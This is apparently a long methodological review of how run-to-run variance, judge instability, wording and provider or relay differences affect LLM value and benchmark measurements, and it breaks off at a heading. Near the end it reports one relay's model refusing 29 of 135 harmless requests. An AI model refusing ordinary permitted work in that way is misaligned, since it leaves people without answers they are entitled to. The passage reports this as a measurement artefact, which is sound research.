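Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the limit on what repetition can do for a capability benchmark. They gave 16 models 99 programming problems with two versions of the prompt, five times each, mostly at temperature 0.3, and an automatic judge marked every program as passed or failed. For each model they calculated

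variance ceiling = 1 + run variance / between variance

This ceiling is the factor by which the variance of the score would fall if the number of runs went from one to infinity, with the problems treated as a sample. The median across 14 of the models was 1.34, so unlimited runs would narrow a confidence interval by only 14%. For the model with the highest ceiling, 1.71, they would narrow it by 23%. The gains are small because models got the same result, pass or fail, in all five runs on about 80% of the problems, which left little variation to average away.

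In the 100-call example, the ceiling is 1 + 0.5 / 1.0, or 1.5, and unlimited runs would reduce the standard error by 18%. Five runs achieve most of that reduction. Value ratings in real studies could have a higher ceiling than Zhou and colleagues' programs, because researchers often use higher temperatures and a model's rating can vary between 5 and 6 on every item. The ceiling applies only when the items are a sample. With a fixed questionnaire, researchers can't add items, but each additional run further reduces the standard error.

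When new items are possible, the researcher has to divide her budget between items and runs. If writing and checking an item costs nothing, she should do a single run with as many items as she can. Her 100 calls would give a standard error of 0.12 with 100 different statements, compared with 0.23 with 20 statements and five runs. But good items take work. If an item costs c(item) and a call costs c(call), the best number of runs in Zhou and colleagues' rule is

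R* = √(run variance × c(item) / (between variance × c(call)))

The total cost is n × (c(item) + R × c(call)). Multiplying it by the variance of the score gives an expression in which one part grows with R and another shrinks, and R* is the value of R at which the two are equal. In the 100-call example, five runs are best if an item costs as much as 50 calls. A call costs about a cent at Kauk's prices, so an item would have to cost 50 cents, which is cheap for a carefully worded statement. The exact cost of an item matters little, though. In Zhou and colleagues' data, five runs were optimal if a problem cost as much as about 88 calls. If the true cost was ten times higher, staying with five runs would have widened the interval by only 1.3%.

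All these formulas assume that runs of the same item are independent of each other. Zhou and colleagues looked for violations by comparing the five numbered requests for each problem, and found no systematic differences. But they had submitted all requests in batches and didn't know the order in which the provider handled them, so they couldn't have detected a slow change over several hours. They also couldn't have detected a cache that returned the same reply five times.

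Averaging repeated runs reduces error less when the runs' errors are positively correlated. If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because all runs took place on the same afternoon, the variance of a five-run average is 1.8 times as large as the formula for independent runs gives. The five runs then reduce error only as much as about 2.8 independent ones would. Zhou and colleagues suggest recording the time of each request or interleaving the requests, so that researchers can check for this dependence.

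A single call is enough to reach the reliability ceiling if the researcher can calculate the expected rating from token probabilities, because this removes the sampling variance. Miller recommends this method but warns against lowering the temperature for the same purpose. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, so the variance between questions is 1/12. At temperature 0, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every one below becomes 0. This also removes the sampling variance, but it triples the variance between questions to 1/4, and more runs can't reduce that variance.

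### Intervals and comparisons between models

The most common mistake is to treat all 100 ratings as independent observations. Their total variance is about 1.5, so the standard error would be √(1.5 / 100), or 0.12. That is about half the correct value of 0.23 for sampled items and well above the correct value of 0.07 for fixed ones. Zhou and colleagues found errors of similar size in real data, where the pooled interval was typically 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the existing ones.

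*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, explains the first error with the design effect from survey research, 1 + ICC × (R − 1). For the 20 items, with five ratings each, the design effect is 1 + 0.67 × 4, or 3.7, so the 100 ratings contain as much information about statements in general as 27 independent ratings.

The researcher can avoid this mistake by averaging the ratings in each cell and calculating the standard error from the 20 means. She can also bootstrap by item. Her program draws 20 items at random from the 20, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all five ratings for each item drawn and computes the mean. It repeats this about 2,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the means as the interval. In the 100-call example, it should draw ten animal items and ten property items each time to preserve the questionnaire's balance.

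In Zhou and colleagues' simulations with 99 problems, nominal 95% intervals from this kind of resampling contained the true value 93.5% to 94.8% of the time, compared with 60% to 72% for pooled intervals. With 20 items, the bootstrap intervals would probably be somewhat too narrow. If the items are fixed, she should use the formula with the run variance, because resampling five runs within each cell gives intervals that are about 10% too narrow.

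When two models rate the same statements, she should compare them statement by statement. She subtracts one model's cell mean from the other's for each statement and calculates the standard error from the 20 differences. Suppose both models have the variances given earlier and their item effects have a correlation of 0.8, because statements that one model endorses strongly tend to appeal to the other. With five runs, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 0.33 if she treats the scores as unrelated. It is 0.17 in the paired calculation, because the item effects that the models share cancel out. A difference of 0.5 points would be 1.5 standard errors in the unpaired analysis, which could easily be chance, and 2.9 in the paired one.

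Researchers can also use the paired standard error to work out how many runs a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, the standard error must be about the difference divided by 2.8. For a difference of 0.2 points, that is about 0.07, which takes ten runs per model on 20 fixed items. If the 20 items are a sample from a larger set, no number of runs is enough, because the standard error can't fall below 0.14. The researcher would instead need about 118 items with five runs each.

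Comparing more than two models raises the chance of a false positive. With ten models there are 45 pairs, and about two of them would appear significantly different even if all ten models were the same. The software library *evalci* (2026) adjusts the results for the number of pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) replaces the paired tests with an analysis of variance that tests all models together. Zhou and colleagues used a paired analysis without such an adjustment and still could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in their ranking.

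Items can also be related to each other. If six of the ten animal statements are about farming, they aren't six independent samples of the model's attitude to animals. Miller's clustered standard error accounts for this by adding the covariance between items in the same group. On a reading test with several questions per passage, it was three times as large as the ordinary standard error. But the correction needs many groups, and *GYROval* puts the usual minimum at about 50. With 11 to 20 groups, tests that should give false alarms 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time. A study that compares 15 models and treats each model as a group is in this range. For such cases, Lin recommends using methods that correct the bias, or checking whether other reasonable analyses lead to the same conclusion.

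### How far to trust the estimated variances

Every recommendation in this section depends on estimated variances, some of which are much harder to estimate than others. In *Where Does the Noise Come From?*, Żatuchin (2026) tried to divide a budget among four sources of variance. He collected 12,933 answers about 20 brands in eight languages from three models, and a classifier rated how positive each answer was. He estimated that repeated runs accounted for 34.8% of the variance in the part of the data with repeats, language for 31.6% and the choice of model for only 1.7%. He concluded that researchers should spend their money on more languages and models, and should stop at five repeats.

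This advice rests on weak estimates. Żatuchin had not yet calculated confidence intervals for them and expected wide ones. The three models came from three companies, and one searched the web while the other two answered from memory, so the 1.7% combines several differences and is estimated from only three values. The same difficulty would arise with one model on three providers, which can reveal a provider effect but are too few to show how large it is in general. If a researcher estimates a provider variance of 0.1 from three providers, and the providers' shifts follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true variance runs from about 0.03 to 4. In the 100-call example with fixed items and five runs, the standard error of a score from one provider could then be anywhere from 0.18 to 2.0.

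The cells also had unequal numbers of runs. Żatuchin repeated only three of his 15 prompts, all asking for a detailed description of the brand, and sent the other 12 once per combination of brand, language and model. The run variance therefore comes from only one kind of request, and applying it to the other prompts assumes that their answers vary as much between runs. A value study would have the same problem if it repeated only its statements about animals. Failed calls can also make cells unequal, and the estimates then depend on which answers are missing.

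Another difficulty was that 91.9% of the answers were rated exactly neutral, so the variance components mostly describe the remaining 8%. A researcher would have the same problem if a judge scored nearly every text 0 on a rare value.

The first version of *The Dice Roll Method* recommended 5, 10 or 15 runs for different purposes, with reliabilities of 0.58, 0.74 and 0.81. Żatuchin withdrew the recommendations after finding that these numbers came from artificial data, which his program had generated and loaded in place of the real answers. He works for a company that sells such measurements, and the method is part of its product.

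A pilot on the researcher's own items is a better guide to the number of runs needed than a published figure. To test small pilots, Zhou and colleagues estimated the ICC from two runs on half of their problems and compared it with the ICC for the other half. The estimates were off by about 0.1 on average. Most of that error came from the choice of problems, since using all five runs only reduced it to 0.08. If a pilot gives an ICC of 0.54 but the true value is 0.44, a reliability of 0.90 takes 12 runs, not the eight calculated from the pilot. It is therefore safer to plan for the lower value, or to recalculate the ICC after the first five runs and add more if necessary.

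## How stable have ratings been in published studies?

Researchers test stability in different ways. Some send the same prompt again, which measures run-to-run variance. Others reword the prompt, repeat the test weeks later, or give the task to another model. They may call any of these results "consistency" or "robustness".

### The same questionnaire in three languages

In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire that places respondents on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. The models rated their agreement on a four-point scale in English, Spanish and French, with each statement in a separate call at temperature 0.5. The researchers ran the questionnaire four times for each model and language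 and lost only a few calls to rate limits.

Repeating the same questions changed the scores little. The standard deviation between runs, calculated from the published variances, had a median of 0.26 points and a maximum of 0.87 across the 30 combinations of model, language and axis. Scores in the whole study spanned 7.4 points on the economic axis and 8.3 on the social axis.

Changing the language usually shifted scores more. The average absolute shift between English and Spanish was 0.80 points on the economic axis and 0.86 on the social axis. GPT-3.5 moved 4.78 points to the right between English and French, with a standard deviation of 1.09 between runs. Levy Yeyati and colleagues compare each shift with its standard deviation between runs, which is a strict test because the standard error of a four-run average is only half as large.

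They also ranked the models and found that four or five of the ten pairs changed order between English and another language. Some of these reversals are much better supported than others. On the economic axis, all four Spanish reversals happened because Mistral Large was furthest to the right in English and furthest to the left in Spanish. The gap to the nearest model was 0.78 points in English and 0.31 in Spanish, each more than twice its standard error. On the social axis, the four models involved in the Spanish reversals were within 0.31 points of each other in Spanish, so four runs can't establish their order, and all four reversals could be due to chance.

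The English scores also give a rough single-run ICC across models of about 0.52 on the economic axis and about 0.86 on the social axis. The economic figure is close to the 0.54 that Kauk found for his probability question. The social figure is higher because the models differ more on that axis, while the run variance is similar on both. Both figures are very uncertain because they come from only five models.

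The researchers tested wording separately. They paraphrased the questionnaire by machine-translating each version into German and back, which changed 53 of the 62 English statements. The models' average answers to the original and paraphrased English statements had a correlation of 0.92, but the English economic scores of four models moved by 0.9 to 2.5 points, compared with a standard deviation between runs of 0.25 to 0.70. Scores can move this much despite a high correlation because small changes in the same political direction add up in the total. The 2.1-point difference between GPT-3.5's English and Spanish economic scores disappeared under the new wording. They ran the paraphrased versions in separate sessions, so some of the change could come from the date rather than the wording.

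Replacing the official Spanish and French versions with machine translations of the English version made less difference, and the resulting shifts between languages correlated at 0.94 or higher with the original ones. The lack of agreement between languages is therefore a solid finding, but the size of a single model's shift depends on the exact wording.

### Ten rankings of 140 statements

A Q-sort is a psychological method in which people sort statements into columns by importance, with a fixed number of places in each column. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) adapted it for 12 models. Each model ranked 140 moral statements from highest to lowest priority, and a program converted the ranking into scores from +4 for the top eight statements to −4 for the bottom eight. The researchers ran the same prompt ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at 0.7, then averaged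 the correlations between the scores from every pair of sorts at the same temperature.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1.000 | 0.934 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.997 | 0.982 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.863 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.803 | 0.865 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.794 | 0.820 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.759 | 0.759 |
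| GPT-5.2 | 0.728 | 0.751 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.599 | 0.773 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.546 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.473 | 0.478 |

A statement typically moves by about two columns out of nine between sorts at GPT-5.1's correlation of 0.473, and by about one column at a correlation of 0.863.

Every sort has the same mean and spread, so these correlations are practically single-run ICCs across statements, and the Spearman–Brown formula applies. For GPT-5.1, the formula predicts a reliability of 0.90 for the average of ten sorts and at least 0.80 for the average of five. A model's average ranking can therefore be well measured even when its single rankings are very unstable.

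Temperature 0 did not make the models more consistent overall. Six of the 12 had a higher correlation at 0.7 than at 0, and two had a lower one. Rounding errors can change the output at many points in a reply that lists 140 statements, and some providers ignore the temperature setting. With ten sorts per condition, small differences could also be due to chance.

The perfect scores of the two smaller Qwen models are suspicious. To score 1.000 at temperature 0.7, a model has to put 140 statements in practically the same order ten times, even though its tokens are sampled at random. A model could do this by copying the order of the statements in the prompt, and a response cache would have the same effect. In either case, the perfect score would not be evidence about the model's values.

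Zheng and colleagues also gave GPT-5.1 a paraphrased prompt, running three sorts with each wording. The average rankings under the two wordings had a correlation of only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7. If the wording had made no difference, the correlation should have been about 0.73, so the paraphrase changed this model's rankings far more than chance did. GPT-5.1 was the least stable of the 12 models, so the others may be less sensitive to wording.

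The study mainly aimed to compare the models with 35 people who had sorted the same statements. At temperature 0, the three least stable models scored as the three most similar to people. This may be an artefact, because the researchers calculated each model's value structure from the variation among its ten sorts. They could not calculate similarity for the smaller Qwen models, because each model's ten sorts were identical.

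### A retest after three to four weeks

Neither of these studies was designed to measure change over time. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (Lee, 2026) repeated part of a forced-choice test after three to four weeks. Eight models chose between two of Schwartz's ten values, such as security and universalism (concern for all people and nature), in settings such as medicine or defence. The prompt specified the values, setting, severity and deadline, and the model had to invent a matching dilemma before choosing. All calls went through OpenRouter at temperature 0.

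Depending on the model, 91.7% to 98.6% of the choices were the same in the retest. Random answers would agree about half the time with two options, so a 91.7% match is weaker evidence of stability than it would be on a seven-point scale. The reported dates also seem inconsistent for two of the models. Lee lists 9 and 10 April 2026 as the access dates for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, and describes the results as a snapshot taken between 16 March and 10 April, but a retest of these two models after at least three weeks could not have taken place before 30 April. The dates for the other six models allow for a three-week gap.

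Lee also gave each model five variants of every condition. The details were the same, but the model wrote a new story each time. All five choices agreed in only 57.4% to 69.2% of cases, and Lee concludes that the instability comes mainly from how the dilemma is framed rather than random noise.

The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because five choices are less likely to all agree than two. If the variants differed only as much as a test and its retest, all five choices would agree at least 80% of the time, even for the least stable model, whose test and retest choices disagree 8.3% of the time. The observed figures are clearly lower, so the evidence supports Lee's conclusion, although the effect is smaller than comparing 57% with 92% suggests. Because the models wrote the stories themselves, the result shows how much their choices depend on their own examples, not how they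 would respond to a dilemma reworded by a researcher.

Lee also reports that at least three of the five choices agreed in 100% of cases, and takes this as evidence of genuine preferences. But with only two options, at least three of five choices always agree, so a model choosing at random would also score 100%.

The consistency tests covered four of the seven settings. Consistency was highest for pairs of very different values, such as hedonism and universalism, and lowest for closely related ones, such as security and universalism. One would expect this if a model has a clear preference in the first case and is nearly indifferent in the second. Lee runs the organisation that owns the test and does not publish the scenario texts, so outsiders can't check how much the variants differ.

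### Judges that rate the same answer ten times

The best evidence on repeated ratings by judge models concerns answer quality. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models rate a better and a worse answer to each of 5,000 prompts. Each judge rated every answer ten times at temperature 0.7, with a different seed each time. The judges saw one answer at a time, without a reference answer, and used a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10.

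For each answer, the researchers measured what share of the ten ratings matched the most common one. The share was 70% to 80% for the most stable judges and 40% to 50% for the least stable, which included Llama 8B and Prometheus, a model trained specifically for judging.

This measure overstates the judges' consistency because each judge's most common rating is taken from the same ten ratings that are compared with it. A judge that chose between 3 and 4 at random, with equal probability, would match its most common rating 62% of the time on average. The least consistent judges must therefore often have spread their ratings over three or more scores. The most consistent judges also give the same rating twice less often than the figures suggest. If a judge gives a 4 in 75% of calls and a 5 in the rest, two calls agree only 62.5% of the time.

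These ratings combine many aspects of quality in one number, whereas a value rating usually measures one thing, which could make it more stable. But values are often only implied in a text, which could make value ratings less stable. The figures are therefore not a good estimate of how much value ratings would vary, but they are a reason to repeat the ratings in a pilot.

### Stable averages over unstable items

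*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) measured how much the total score and the individual verdicts change when a judge model is run again. Yorke used Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares two models' answers to 500 programming and maths prompts. The judge, a fixed snapshot of GPT-4.1 at temperature 0, compared answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. It saw each pair in both orders and each time gave one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Yorke averaged the two verdicts and counted the result as a win, a loss or a tie. She did three identical runs on the same day.

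On average, 21.2% of the prompts had a different outcome between two identical runs. The overall score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50, so it varied by at most 1.2 points.

The total was stable because the changes nearly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini, a difference of seven. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a difference of about ten would have been typical. Random errors in individual verdicts are therefore enough to explain both the many changes and the steady total.

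Even a change of about a point can shift a model's position in a close ranking. When Yorke scored the three runs by Arena-Hard's own method and compared them with results for 27 other models, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th.

Most changes were on close cases, as with Jev's verdicts. Yorke used a separate run to measure how clear each verdict was. Of the prompts with an exact tie in that run, 43.4% changed outcome between two other runs, compared with about 5% of those with the clearest verdicts.

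She then changed the judge's instructions, and in an earlier experiment, the judge itself. The table compares each change with a simple repeat.

| What changed | Prompts with a different outcome | Size of the change in overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.2% | 1.2 at most |
| Added a description of the task as coding help | 23.3% | 0.5 |
| Put accuracy first in the criteria | 26.9% | 0.5 |
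| Asked for the verdict without reasoning | 41.6% | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 38.3% | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 35.0% | 4.0 |

The new criteria account for only about seven percentage points of the 26.9% change rate in the third row, because identical runs of the two versions already differ on about 20% of prompts (first row). Most studies of prompt wording have no such baseline, so some of the sensitivity they report may be ordinary run-to-run variation.

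Changing the judge reduced agreement more than rerunning the same judge did. Yorke measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged 0.76 between identical runs of GPT-4.1, but was only 0.44 between GPT-4.1 and Gemini and 0.55 between GPT-4.1 and Claude. The overall score barely changed when Gemini replaced GPT-4.1, although 38.3% of the outcomes were different.

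Yorke ran the default judge in May and again in August under a model name that was not tied to a snapshot. About 19% of the outcomes changed, which is no more than changed between two runs on the same day.

The version without reasoning was much more repeatable, with only 5.6% of outcomes changing between identical runs. Suzuki found the opposite with his medical documents, probably because most of his models drew tokens at random, while Yorke's judge always took the most likely one. The more repeatable version wasn't necessarily better. It rated 43.5% of the prompts as ties, compared with 18.5% for the default version. Yorke had also dropped other instructions from its prompt.

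Errors cancel out this well only when there are many items and the errors are independent. In the 100-call example, the run variance of a rating is 0.5, so the average of ten animal statements varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.22 points, compared with 0.03 for an average of 500 statements. A researcher with a short questionnaire therefore can't assume her averages will be as stable as a large benchmark's. Averaging also doesn't reduce an error that shifts all items in the same direction, such as the four-point drop when Yorke removed the reasoning.

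Unstable items matter less when researchers compare two models on a large set of texts, because they need only the average. But if they use a judge to pick out the texts that oppose a value, or train another model on its individual verdicts, each error stays in the data. They then need to call the judge several times for each text, or at least for each text near the threshold.

### Are ratings less reliable than rankings?

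Kim and colleagues argue that researchers should have judges rank texts and not rate them. They sampled 10,000 texts for each of Schwartz's values. Besides the ratings from −10 to +10, they had the models rank small groups of texts, usually pairs, by how strongly they support the value. A statistical model, Plackett–Luce, then turned the results into a score θ for each text. For a pair, it gives the probability that text i beats text j as

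exp(θ(i)) / (exp(θ(i)) + exp(θ(j)))

The researchers converted the scores to the same scale as the ratings and compared the two methods.

| Measure | Ratings | Rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of a text's score across judge models | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Largest difference between judge models | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Score changes sign between judge models | 48% | 29% |
| Change in score after rewording the prompt | 3.6 | 2.3 |
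| Right sign, according to human labels | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Right order of two texts, according to human labels | 77.4% | 84.2% |

Rankings did better than ratings on every measure in the table. The first three measures compare different judge models, and the fourth compares different wordings. The table is good evidence that judges disagree about ratings, but it doesn't show run-to-run variance because none of the measures involves sending the same prompt to the same judge twice.

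The comparison may also favour rankings because each ranking score combines many comparisons. If each rating came from a single call, some of the gap would reflect the larger number of calls behind the rankings. Combining calls removes only a judge's random variation and leaves its consistent bias. For random variation to explain the whole drop from 12.6 to 2.1, a single rating would need a variance across runs of 10.5, or a standard deviation of 3.2 points.

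Girrbach and colleagues' study allows a rough estimate of how much pooling could explain. Its best judges chose their most common score about three times in four. If their other ratings were one step away on the five-point scale, the standard deviation would be 0.43. On a scale from −10 to +10, that is equivalent to 2.2 points, or a variance of 4.7. Pooling could then explain about 45% of the gap. The share would be smaller if Kim and colleagues' judges ran at a low temperature or if their ratings varied less on the finer scale, and larger if their ratings varied as much as those of Girrbach's weakest judges. Pooling could therefore explain an important part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

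Much of the remaining gap probably comes from how judges use the scale. If one judge rates every text three points higher than another, their ratings differ but their rankings are identical. Researchers can correct this without rankings by subtracting each judge's mean and dividing by that judge's standard deviation, and a fair comparison would apply this correction to the ratings first. The sign changes are also hard to compare because a ranking has no natural zero, so whether a text in the middle gets a slightly positive or negative score depends on how the researchers convert ranks to numbers.

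Kim and colleagues also asked 25 people to rate texts. The ranking scores differed from the human ratings by 1.4 points on average. Ratings by Qwen3, the best single judge, differed by 2.1 points, and ratings by Phi-4 and Mistral differed by 4.2. In this test, choosing a better judge improved accuracy more than switching from the best judge's ratings to rankings.

One weakness of ratings is that they often produce ties, whereas a judge that has to rank the answers must choose between them. Girrbach and colleagues compared the ratings of the better and the worse answer in each pair and found that Llama 3.3 70B gave both the same score in 42.5% of pairs on a five-point scale and 27.1% on a ten-point scale. When the scores differed, the model agreed with GPT-4's preference 87% of the time on the five-point scale and 84% on the ten-point scale.

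The expected rating, calculated from token probabilities, also avoids most ties because it is a decimal number. In Girrbach and colleagues' tests, this method or a similar one based on the probability of "yes" generally picked the better answer at least as often as ordinary ratings did, with gains of up to five percentage points. This suggests some of the apparent advantage of rankings comes from rounding the ratings to whole numbers. The method did not work with every judge. Prometheus failed to follow the prompts, and Qwen3 14B's probabilities were a poor guide to quality.

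Rankings and forced choices can also vary with chance or context. GPT-5.1's ranking of the 140 statements changed greatly between identical runs and even more with a new wording. On Arena-Hard, a fifth of the outcomes changed even though the judge compared two answers side by side. The models in Lee's study often switched between two values when they wrote a new story about the same conflict. These tasks differ in difficulty from rating a single statement, so their figures can't show which method is more reliable in general.

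A direct test would use the same items, the same judge and the same number of calls for both methods. In the 100-call example, the researcher already has five ratings of each of the 20 statements. She could use another 100 calls to compare pairs of statements, with each statement appearing in ten comparisons. She could then repeat both measurements and, for each method, correlate the first set of 20 scores with the second. The method with the higher correlation would be more reliable for that number of calls, at least for ordering these statements.

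## How much does the result depend on the provider?

The provider variance of 0.1 in the 100-call example was invented. No published study appears to have measured the real provider effect for value ratings, which would require changing the provider while keeping the model, items and settings the same. Researchers have compared providers on maths problems, factual questions and samples of ordinary text, and some of the differences were large. How much these differences would affect value ratings depends on their causes.

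### Why endpoints with the same model name differ

Many providers save memory by storing a model's weights in fewer bits than the developer used, for example 8 or 4 instead of 16. A provider rounds the weights only once, so the rounding error for a given prompt is the same on every call, unlike batch effects, which change from call to call. If the coarser weights raise z for "6" by 0.2 in the earlier model that was almost evenly split between 5 and 6, the expected rating at temperature 1 rises from 5.46 to 5.51. At temperature 0, the rating changes from 5 to 6 in every run.

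The provider's software also wraps each prompt in a chat template, which marks where each message starts and ends. If the template is wrong, the model may continue the statement like a story and never write a digit. It may also answer less like the assistant it was trained to be, which could shift its apparent values. OpenAI publishes a test for providers to check this part of their set-up for its open models, as Willison (2025) notes in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*.

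Default temperatures also differ between providers, and the hen statement's expected rating differed by 0.2 points between temperatures 0 and 1. Some providers also apply a presence penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from z for every token that has already appeared in the reply. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for checking endpoints, reports a penalty of about 1.5 at one developer's own endpoint. Suppose the model mentions a 5, but not a 4 or a 6, while reasoning about the hen statement. At temperature 1, this penalty would reduce the chance of a final 5 from 60% to 25% and raise the expected rating from 5.20 to 5.37.

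Specifying every setting helps only if the provider applies them. *API-TAIL* examined 36 endpoints for two open models and found that ten ignored the temperature setting, used weights of about 4 bits, or openly added their own system prompt. Ignoring the reasoning setting could affect measured values even more. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five model families on 100 moral scenarios with thinking mode on and off, and found systematic changes in judgment within the same model.

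A system prompt is an instruction that the model reads before the user's message. If a provider secretly tells the model to stay neutral on disputed questions, ratings on a seven-point scale could all move towards 4. They might also become more repeatable, so a high ICC across runs would not rule out a hidden instruction of this kind.

Bugs in the inference software, the program that runs the model, can cause several of these problems even when the provider means to serve the model exactly as released.

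Finally, a provider can answer with a cheaper model. The researcher then measures the wrong model if this happens on every call, but if it happens on only some calls, much of the error looks like noise. Suppose the advertised model rates the hen statement 5.2 on average and a cheaper model rates it 3.0, both with a run variance of 0.36. If 10% of calls go to the cheaper model, the average falls only to 4.98, but the run variance rises to 0.80. The researcher might conclude that the advertised model is undecided about caged hens.

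### Open models on commercial servers

In August 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b through 11 providers. The company ran the model on the 30 problems of a 2025 maths competition 32 times through each provider, with reasoning effort set to high. Willison gives the median scores from the first test and from an update on 20 August, after some providers had fixed faults.

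| Provider | First test | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |

CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its score. A Microsoft employee attributed Azure's score to its servers running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort. Nobody had explained Amazon's lower score when Willison wrote.

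These figures show how quickly an endpoint can change, but they are more than a year old and don't show how the providers perform today. Two researchers who used Azure, one at the beginning of that August and one at the end, would have measured different set-ups under the same name, and both would have recorded the reasoning effort as "high".

The size of the differences between providers in maths scores doesn't predict how much their value ratings would differ. A maths problem has one correct answer, so almost any fault lowers the score, but the same fault could raise a value rating, lower it or leave it unchanged. The reasoning setting behind Azure's low score is still relevant to value ratings, because reasoning settings also affect moral judgments.

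Moonshot AI, which develops the open Kimi models, also found that wrong sampling settings caused a significant share of the odd benchmark scores users had reported for Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that the company's own API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top_p of 0.95 in thinking mode, and that the company released the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a set of six checks for other companies' endpoints. The first checks whether an endpoint enforces the required settings, and an endpoint that fails does not proceed to the others. The other five test reading text in images, reasoning about images, maths, tool calls and programming. All six checks together take about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

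Moonshot published reference scores for its own API, including 98.4% on the 2025 maths competition, averaged over 32 runs. It says that differences between its API and other vendors' are widespread, but the announcement gives no scores for the others and only promises a public leaderboard. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, and its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* promotes the official API alongside the test, so its claim needs independent support. The gpt-oss results provide that support only in a general way.

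Of the six checks, the one on settings is the most relevant to value ratings. Moonshot included the long maths problems because short tests can miss some faults, such as errors in the intermediate calculations that a server stores. Like rounding errors, these faults probably affect a one-digit reply less than a long chain of reasoning.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examines the market for hosted open models in the last quarter of 2025. It argues that a model name doesn't identify what a customer uses, because endpoints differ in speed, maximum prompt length, accepted parameters and error handling, and change over time. Of the 29 providers observed, 24 offered at least one DeepSeek model. The study did not test whether the replies were equivalent, so it can't show whether ratings would differ between providers.

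Li and colleagues' calculations show why an aggregator might switch providers in the middle of a measurement. Choosing the provider by price lowered the cost of Qwen3-32B by 37.8%, and choosing by speed raised the throughput of DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90%. An aggregator that chooses this way can send the remaining runs to a different endpoint when a provider cuts its price or when traffic is heavy. The researchers work for the company behind AI Ping, which supplied the data, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the choice of provider matters.

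### Relays and what changed within three weeks

A relay resells access to other companies' models, often below the official price. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the official model usually answers correctly and that at least two of three cheaper models usually get wrong. They sent each question five times to the relay and five times to the official API, then compared the shares of correct answers.

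Seven of the ten low-price relays differed from the official API on at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. In the worst case, a relay's Opus 5 answered 40.9% of the questions correctly, while the official API's Opus 5 answered all of them. The difference between the price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the relays weren't a random sample. The test also treats five answers to one question as independent, which makes differences look more certain than they are.

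Wu and colleagues repeated the test after 11 to 18 days on 35 of the 36 pairs of relay and model. Nine pairs differed from the official API both times, five only the first time, two only the second time, and 19 neither time. Three of the five that differed only the first time had been less than nine percentage points below the official score, so small random changes could have moved them across the threshold. The other two, both relays serving Astra, had been 18 and 24 points below and were now within about three points. Both relays still did badly on Opus 5, so whatever changed affected only Astra.

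By contrast, Astra on one relay that charged the official price fell from 2.4 points above the official model to 24.8 points below it. Some of its replies included the false claim that the 2026 Super Bowl had not taken place yet, while other replies to the same question were correct. One explanation is that the relay had started sending part of its traffic to an older model.

The researchers did not compare the official API with itself over the same interval, so they can't say how often a pair would change category by chance. But the official models scored between 95% and 100% in every round, so chance is unlikely to explain a 27-point swing.

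Some of their observations are more relevant to value ratings than the accuracy scores are. For one question, the official API counted 36 input tokens, while three relays reported more than 4,400. The extra tokens could come from a hidden system prompt, or the relays could be reporting false numbers. A fourth relay reported about 4,200 extra tokens in the second round, yet its Astra was as accurate as the official one. A hidden prompt can change how a model rates caged hens without affecting its factual answers, so a relay that passes a knowledge test may still be unsuitable for measuring values.

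In the second round, Opus 5 refused 29 of 135 harmless requests through another relay, compared with one through the official API. Value statements are often more sensitive than quiz questions, so refusals through a relay like this could cause even more missing ratings.

### A judge served by ten providers

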